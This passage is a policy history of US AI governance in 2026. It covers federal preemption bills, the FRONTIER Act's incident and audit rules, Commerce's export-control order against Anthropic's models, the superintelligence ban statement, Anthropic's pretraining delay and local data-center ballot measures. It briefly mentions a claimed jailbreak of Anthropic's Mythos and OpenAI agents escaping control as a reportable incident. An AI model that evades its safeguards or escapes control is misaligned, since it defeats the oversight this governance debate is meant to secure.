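Blackburn released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026. She presented it as a way to give Trump his single federal rulebook while protecting children, creators, conservatives and communities. It would have overridden state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, along with most state laws on digital imitations of people. In exchange, AI developers would have owed users a duty of care, which would have legally required them to prevent foreseeable harm. Platforms would have had new duties toward children and lost the protection of Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. This trade was aimed at AI populists on the right, whose main complaint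 was the power of technology companies.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different bargain in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they published on June 4. In a Bloomberg Government article, "America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence," they argued that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines" and that only a law written by both parties would last. Four colleagues, two from each party, joined them, including Scott Peters, a California Democrat who had signed Lofgren's letter against SB 1047.

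Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated the use of AI, and lawsuits over defective products could have continued. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, explains that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject.

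In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report incidents, and undergo outside audits. They would have had to hire an "independent verification organization," a private firm licensed by the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to judge whether their precautions were good enough. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the company. The bill would also have authorized $100 million a year for the testing center, whose existing appropriation was $15 million.

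Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and preempt others. Those others included AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of every size publish summaries of their training data, and the part of SB 942 that requires watermarks on AI-generated content from companies with more than a million monthly users. Federal officials would have written voluntary standards to replace the watermark rule.

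Roll Call noticed that the distinction between federalizing and preempting appeared only in the explanation, not in the bill itself. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the language could preempt all three frontier laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the draft would not override Illinois's law. Such a basic disagreement would probably have ended up in court.

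The line between development and use was also hard to draw. A state might, for example, bar chatbots from giving children instructions for self-harm. That rule would govern use, but a company might be able to comply only by training its model differently. It could then argue that the state was regulating development.

### Who rejected the June draft

The loudest opposition to the draft came from people who wanted stronger rules. On the day of its release, the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said it did "not meet the enormity of the moment." The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed its preemption clause, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). So did Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety group, which had already run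 advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

The safety group's president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. A federal floor would let a state add its own rules, such as requiring companies to report incidents within 24 hours, while a ceiling would block them even if Congress never acted again. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and its use of independent verifiers but still opposed the preemption. He wanted a national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts."

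Some critics overstated their case, including Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, who said the draft gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return." Trahan's office listed civil rights and consumer privacy laws among those the draft would preserve, and the audits went beyond anything California required. But Haworth had reason to doubt that states would keep much enforcement power. Trahan's office had said that sharing enforcement would keep Washington from being "a single point of failure." State attorneys general could have sued companies under the draft, but the federal government could have frozen any such suit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner.

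Conservatives and the industry had separate complaints. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter." NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected to the "aggressive auditing regime," which it said could expose trade secrets. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted preemption but planned to pass it in another committee's bill instead of Obernolte's.

These objections are the best evidence that the dispute was not a contest between doomers and accelerationists. Most of the safety groups that commented publicly rejected the offer, even though it included independent checks on the largest developers, which safety groups had sought since SB 1047. Part of the technology industry also objected to the terms, although they included the preemption the industry had wanted for a year. A single scale from caution to speed cannot explain why Carson and Roy opposed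 the same clause.

But only some of the opponents cared about state power for its own sake. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, called the draft the best federal framework yet but said Congress should not pass it. It would have welcomed a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Roy objected to preemption itself, whereas LawAI and Steinhauser objected to the terms, and better terms could win them over.

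### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists as H.R. 9925 with five original cosponsors. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for public disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law as laws the bill targets. The summary mentions no expiry date, so these limits on states, though narrower than those in the June draft, could last longer than that draft's three years.

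California's training-data law falls outside those areas and would probably survive. The bill would override state laws where the states already agreed most, since California and New York had nearly the same frontier rules by then. States had passed more than a hundred other AI laws in the first half of 2026 alone, so companies that complain of a patchwork would still have to deal with most of it.

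The new bill put developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations into tiers, with thresholds measured over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All frontier developers | Any | Any | Report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, undergo a yearly compliance audit and register with the government |
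| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed verification organization for continuing assessments |

If the company from the earlier example, with $600 million in annual revenue, had spent $2 billion on AI development in three years, the June draft would have required it to hire a verification organization. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would be a large developer and need only the compliance audit. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that audit would certify whether a developer follows its chosen framework, and only very large developers would have someone check whether their safety practices are adequate. Obernolte and Trahan thus limited the strictest check to the richest companies. As under SB 53, a well-funded lab with little revenue would have only the lightest duties.

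Other provisions became tougher. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under SB 53, the theft of a model or a loss of control counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' escape that month. Fines for breaking the disclosure, audit and verification rules could reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

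The sponsors also added an emergency power for the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. A company that violated an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations would be crimes. This would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The provision would therefore also limit the executive branch, which had become somewhat urgent after the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

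The narrower preemption clause won some critics over. Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group, now backed the bill because the clause answered its main concern, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions." AVERI is a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, so it had an interest in the auditing provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption, and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

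The two sponsors could describe the same bill to different audiences without adopting each other's reasons. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presented it as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules, while Trahan spoke of public confidence that companies were developing powerful models responsibly. Stix and Maas had recommended this kind of agreement in 2021. It held even though the sponsors came from different parties and their bill concerned loss of control, the fear most closely associated with doomers.

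### The Senate talks

Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described talks among Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They were considering a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and a federal power to block the release of unsafe models. Developers could challenge a block in court. The bill would also override state laws. The senators had not settled who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have, and they had published no text.

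Cruz, the Republican who wrote the Senate version of the moratorium, was now discussing a power that SB 1047 had not given California. He still wanted preemption, but getting it would now take larger concessions. He had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to work on child safety. Meanwhile, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

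Cantwell was not part of Thune's negotiations. In October she published six principles, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Under them, a federal standards agency would write safety standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and auditors would confirm that companies complied. The principles also covered children's use of AI, worker training and the use of AI in important decisions about people. They combined the main concerns of AI safety and AI ethics, as Biden's executive order had. Cruz said that a federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws."

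### After the midterms

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends on January 3, so supporters will have to introduce them again.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | What it offers in return | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Nearly all AI laws, for ten years | Nothing | Removed from the budget bill on July 1, 2025, and left out of the defense bill |
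| Blackburn's draft | Frontier safety laws and most digital imitation laws | Duty of care, child protection, end of Section 230 | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Laws on AI development, for three years | Frameworks, audits and independent verification | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Tiered duties and emergency orders | Introduced in the House; Trahan is revising it |
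| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | State AI laws, scope undecided | Duty of care and power to block releases | Not enacted |

Trahan treats the FRONTIER Act as a starting point now that her party has won. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she describes changes that would place independent evaluators inside the largest labs and make companies report near misses. The government could also order corrections or pause a model when a developer failed to reduce catastrophic risk adequately. Under July's version, it could act only if the danger was imminent.

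She also warns that the moratorium would have erased SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's audit law. Her July bill targeted the same three laws but would have replaced them with federal duties. She considers the argument that rules help China "debunked," because AI companies have stayed in California since SB 53 took effect. That is weak evidence about a stricter law, since SB 53 required little that the companies were not already doing.

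Other Democrats have different priorities. Chuck Schumer, who expects to become majority leader, wants to protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centers, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies. Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House science committee, still talks about combining responsible rules with innovation. Lieu's commission planned to give the party's House leader a framework by the end of the year.

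Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass each year. Republicans had tried to attach the moratorium to the defense bill. Without a crisis that changes Trump's mind, a federal safety law will need Republican support, and Republican negotiators have asked for preemption in every round since 2025.

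## Federal controls on AI models under a deregulating administration

While Congress argued over state laws, the Trump administration began deciding when some AI models could reach the public, without any new legislation. In June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. These interventions were unexpected given that administration officials had talked like accelerationists throughout 2025 and had dropped several of President Biden's AI rules.

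### The record of 2025

Vice President JD Vance signaled the administration's approach in February 2025 at an international AI summit in Paris, the successor to the one in Seoul. He told delegates that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

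In May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule limiting exports of AI chips and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation," according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the name of the department's AI testing body, created under Biden, from the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." In August David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong."

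The renamed center still had the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the vocabulary changed more than the work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes giving models human values, to AI security, which includes protection against cyberattacks. Officials who had ridiculed talk of safety could therefore restrict a model on security grounds without retracting their earlier remarks.

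### The June 2026 order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company let only a few partners use it. The White House drafted an executive order asking developers to give the government access to such models for up to 90 days before release. Trump pulled the draft on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals (Arnold & Porter, 2026). On June 2, he signed a revised version that cut the 90 days to 30.

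*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models," using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

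That clause denies agencies any new licensing power under that section, but it does not prohibit them from using their existing powers, which section 5 leaves untouched.

Close observers of the order disagreed about which camp had won. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* took it as proof that accelerationists "still rule the roost." The Foundation for American Innovation thought the order set up involuntary licensing and called it voluntary. The law firm A&O Shearman described the 30-day period as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

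### The letter to Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

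An administration official explained the government's reasons to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Another company had claimed that it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get around its safeguards against misuse. Officials had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It argued that, by that standard, no leading developer could release a new model. Anthropic still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a process that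 Congress had written into law.

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip makers about particular customers in China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter to Anthropic relied on two powers. A 2018 export control law lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and regulations let it require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

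Mayer Brown found Commerce's action novel in two ways. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a technology subject to export controls. It also treated using the model over the internet as an export. Someone who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model, and Commerce had said in opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that they thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce had also turned a rule about a few countries' intelligence services into a worldwide ban that covered, for example, a Canadian lawyer using Fable to check a contract. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

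On June 26 Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

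### The request to OpenAI

In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI agreed and on June 26 gave access to about 20 government-approved companies. Chief executive Sam Altman announced the limited launch as "bad news." The administration cleared a broad release on July 8.

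Neither side cited a law that required OpenAI to wait, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But Commerce had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier.

| | June 2 order | June 12 letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The president's authority over federal agencies | 2018 export control law and existing regulations | None cited |
| Could the company refuse? | Yes | No, except by going to court | Yes, formally |
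| Who decided | National Security Agency director, for which models are covered | Commerce | White House offices |
| How long it lasted | No end date | 18 days | Less than two weeks after the limited launch |

### Whether this is licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that the government now licenses AI models. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but he argues that the government now decides what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. He considers the program "voluntary in name only" because a company that saw what happened to Anthropic cannot safely refuse a request.

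The administration denies this. A White House official told CNBC that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases and that any testing or meetings are voluntary (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House also posted around the time of the June order that it was not overseeing AI models because such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

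The official's answer matches the text of the June order, but not what happened to Anthropic. The June 12 letter imposed a licensing requirement in the ordinary sense, because it made an activity illegal without official permission. It formally covered only exports, but that was enough to take a product sold online worldwide off the market. OpenAI's case depends on how real the threat was. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, was asked what would happen if the next developer did not volunteer. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

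Conner's claim about a lasting system is harder to establish, because the public evidence comes mostly from two companies in one month. CNBC's sources said that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval, but the White House has not published the rules. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August without releasing it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that it would exempt lower-cost open models. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) lists some of the questions this secrecy leaves, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may share their models with other governments. The administration later refused to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's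 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Federal officials went further than California had tried to. SB 1047 would have let developers decide whether to release a model, and the state attorney general would have needed a court order to stop a release. The Commerce Department stopped two models with a private letter that, according to Kessler, did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

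The objections also did not follow the usual divisions. In May the free-market James Madison Institute had warned that a government that vets models could extract concessions from the companies, including limits on speech. Conner feared that a president could give allies early access and deny it to opponents. At the House hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat who had signed the letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047, asked whether the government could legally compel the next company to come forward. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

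### Why the administration acted

Officials said the controls were a response to hacking, and much of the evidence supports that explanation. Mythos could help attackers, and the government restored it first to American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, which could use it to find and fix their own flaws. On the day Commerce lifted the controls, the CIA director compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. But if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, Commerce restricted one company's product over abilities that a competitor's product also had. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and Commerce has not published its evidence.

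A feud with Anthropic could explain that difference. The Defense Department had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February, after Anthropic insisted on limits on how the military could use its models, and the company was also funding political groups that favored AI rules. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in Transformer, suggested that officials may not have been very frightened of the model and may have been using the law against a company they disliked. Lee (2026) pointed out in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that the request to OpenAI two weeks later counts against this as the whole explanation. By the official's account, Anthropic had also received a request, and got an order only after turning it down. The feud may have made officials quicker to issue that order, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to delay both companies'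 models.

A real change of view about regulation is the least convincing explanation for the controls. Trump rejected the 90-day draft, and the order he signed opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation." Kessler told the hearing that he expected more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security." In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model that had nearly caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, warned that "this is how you lose the AI race."

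Security concerns therefore seem to have outweighed ideology in particular cases, though the ideology changed little. The accelerationist label predicted Sacks's actions fairly well. Axios credited him with getting the clause against licensing into the June order, and he objected when the controls went further. The label was a poor predictor of what the government as a whole would do, because the government also includes agencies whose job is to keep dangerous technology from foreign rivals. Beating China was one of the administration's main reasons for wanting faster AI, and that goal could also justify keeping a powerful model out of foreign hands.

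The label may have influenced the form of the controls. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology and so was not a neutral critic, blamed earlier "dismissiveness of the risks" for a lack of preparation and expert staff, which left an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" of approvals (PYMNTS). Commerce did already have a testing center and agreements with both companies for early access to their models. Those agreements gave it information but no published standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release. After a year of attacking AI rules, officials had none to apply when they wanted to stop a release, so Lutnick used an export law written for other purposes.

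### Controls without Congress

Congress did not vote on any of these controls. A later president can cancel the June order in a day, as Trump canceled Biden's, and the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. Commerce lifted the letter to Anthropic after 18 days, so the customer's lawsuit may never produce a ruling on whether the letter was legal.

The power to send such letters will probably outlast the order because it rests on a law that stays in force under any president. Unless a court or Congress rejects Commerce's new reading of that law, a future commerce secretary could cite the Anthropic case as a precedent. An administration more worried about catastrophe could use the power to stop models that this one would allow, and one friendly to the industry could leave it unused. Companies cannot plan around either approach, and neither gives the public the safety plans that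 California requires companies to publish.

Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night it switched off its models. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act would provide part of this. Until a law passes, officials can restrict a model under the export rules without publishing their reasons.

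## Calls to halt: the superintelligence statement and data center bans

The Commerce Department kept two models off the market for 18 days, but two separate movements want much longer halts. One wants to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The other wants to stop companies from building data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. These disputes come closer than any others over AI to a literal choice between pausing and building.

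### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had written the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter statement. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports going ahead and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

The pause letter would have stopped the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The new prohibition had no end date but covered only superintelligence, which nobody had built. A company could have signed it and kept training larger models until somebody decided that the next one would be superintelligent. The text did not specify who would decide that, or how to measure consensus or public support. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the vagueness was deliberate. He thought experts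 and legislators should work out definitions after the public had agreed that it wanted a ban.

More than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed the superintelligence statement by the day of its release, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute was especially pleased to have both Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

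Tegmark says he invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign, and none did. The heads of three leading labs had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which proposed no policy, but the new text would have barred a technology their companies were working toward.

### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark used the difference between the two lists of names to divide safety advocates into two camps. Camp A wants to race to superintelligence safely. Its members think market competition, weak regulation or China means someone will build it whatever they do, so a careful company or country should build it first. Camp B wants nobody to race, because its members expect a race to end in uncontrollable machines, tyranny or extinction. Tegmark thought the division also predicted people's views on policy, with Camp A leaning toward voluntary commitments and Camp B toward binding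 standards like those for new medicines. He complained that most politicians had missed this division and only asked whether he was for or against AI.

Other safety advocates objected that asking people which side they were on would make the sides more real. Bristow and colleagues had the same worry about the labels "safety" and "ethics." Some also found the choice too crude, since a person might want a worldwide agreement to stop, want more safety research in case no agreement came, and still think that a fairly responsible company should not stop by itself. An OpenAI employee refused to sign because he thought that nobody could define superintelligence well enough to prohibit it, and that a ban would drive development into secrecy.

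Tegmark's defenders replied that the statement had ended a misleading alliance. People who wanted to prevent superintelligence and people who wanted to build it carefully had both called themselves AI safety advocates, and outsiders took them for one movement. The defenders argued that the two groups already had opposite goals, and that calling the difference a matter of nuance hid this.

The dispute is hard to settle because both sides could be right. The disagreement existed before Tegmark named it, since some of the people who signed the extinction statement ran companies that others wanted to stop. But a name can affect who is willing to work with whom. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an online essay, argues for cooperation on the grounds that seeking a slowdown and preparing for a race are not opposed, though people who are optimistic about safety tend to choose preparing for a race and mix mostly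 with others who agree.

### Stopping alone or staying ahead

The dispute became much more heated in the fall of 2026. On September 9, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown in the following days. Safety advocates then had to decide what to ask of a company whose leaders agreed with much of what the advocates said.

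By November 10, *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) had described a debate over whether advocates should try to persuade developers to stop improving their models or try to keep the developers they considered most responsible in the lead.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had supported SB 1047, argued against demanding that companies stop alone. His preferred plan in Alexander (2026), *Against SURA*, is Plan A, a global pause lasting decades. Plan C is for a world where nobody can get one. If two careful companies shared a six-month lead over everyone else, they would stop at the same time, spend most of the six months using their most advanced models to study how to control superintelligence, and release it just before their rivals caught up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous, but he cannot think of a better one if the race goes on.

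Plan C requires careful companies to have a lead. If they stop now while everyone else continues, they lose that lead and the plan becomes impossible. Alexander thinks a company that stops by itself would do little or nothing to bring about a global pause, so the world would lose its fallback for almost no gain.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, criticizes the way companies use this reasoning in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you expect to do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances" that make racing seem necessary. Katja Grace, another safety researcher, thinks her colleagues worry too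 much about overdoing a halt. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that stopping AI too much would do far less harm than stopping it too little, and that people would be unlikely to forget to restart something so useful.

On November 18, a day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement* (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

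Tegmark and Soares signed it, which fits Tegmark's division. So did Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, along with the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Like the coalition against the state-law moratorium, the signatories opposed the same thing but wanted different policies. The text accuses Anthropic of recklessness, which offends people who want a halt, and of lobbying for "self-serving regulation," which offends people who want fewer rules.

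### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a training delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described it as the second part of an essay Amodei wrote in September calling for a slowdown. Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are great, but he wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely."

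Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. He says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

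The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of the six-week delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. The setback is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

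Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide ranges, and they assume that companies apply the waiting period to every improvement.

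The essay is also a test of Tegmark's claim that Camp A prefers voluntary commitments. Amodei asks for mandatory testing by government or licensed outsiders, and wants the government to be able to block the training and release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports both, but he and Amodei disagree about whether to stop. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about an international deal. If China refused, he would want research to resume as slowly as possible without the United States losing to China. By the end of 2026, Tegmark's camps therefore predicted people's views on a halt much better than their views on regulation.

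Congress had not banned superintelligence by early December 2026. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) include such bans among ideas that might get serious consideration after the Democrats' victory.

### Data centers on the ballot

Voters had already acted against data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose to limit them in 40, according to Montminy (2026), *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes the same total of 41 from CNBC. Other tallies differ, depending on what they include. Redbud Consulting counted 38 of 44 restrictions passing, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Data-Center Foes Take Congress; 40% of Capacity in Pause States* (2026).

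Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and Illinois had seven. Some measures were much weaker than others. Montminy sorted the 50 local measures scheduled for 2026, including those on November 3, into four types.

| Type of measure | Number in 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | 24 | Conneaut, Ohio, banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts |
| Advisory question | 10 | Bloomington, Illinois, asked voters whether to pause data centers |
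| Decision on one project | 9 | Clarksville, Arkansas, asked voters to uphold bonds for a data center |
| Approval or zoning rule | 7 | Some measures make developers post financial guarantees |

A fifth of the measures therefore had no legal force, and some of the moratoriums last only 180 days. Still, residents had to work to get most of these questions on the ballot. In a September count, 31 of 38 measures had qualified through citizens' petitions.

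Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters worried about data centers' use of water, electricity and land, and about noise from their cooling systems and generators. Trapnell also cites a Bowling Green State University poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers. Ohio voted for Trump by 11 points in 2024, so many of the ban's supporters must have been Republicans.

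In Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily traces the anger at AI to an older distrust of technology companies, especially social media platforms. He adds that AI executives increased that distrust by warning of job losses and other dangers. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard less about any one harm than about a feeling that life was changing too fast to control.

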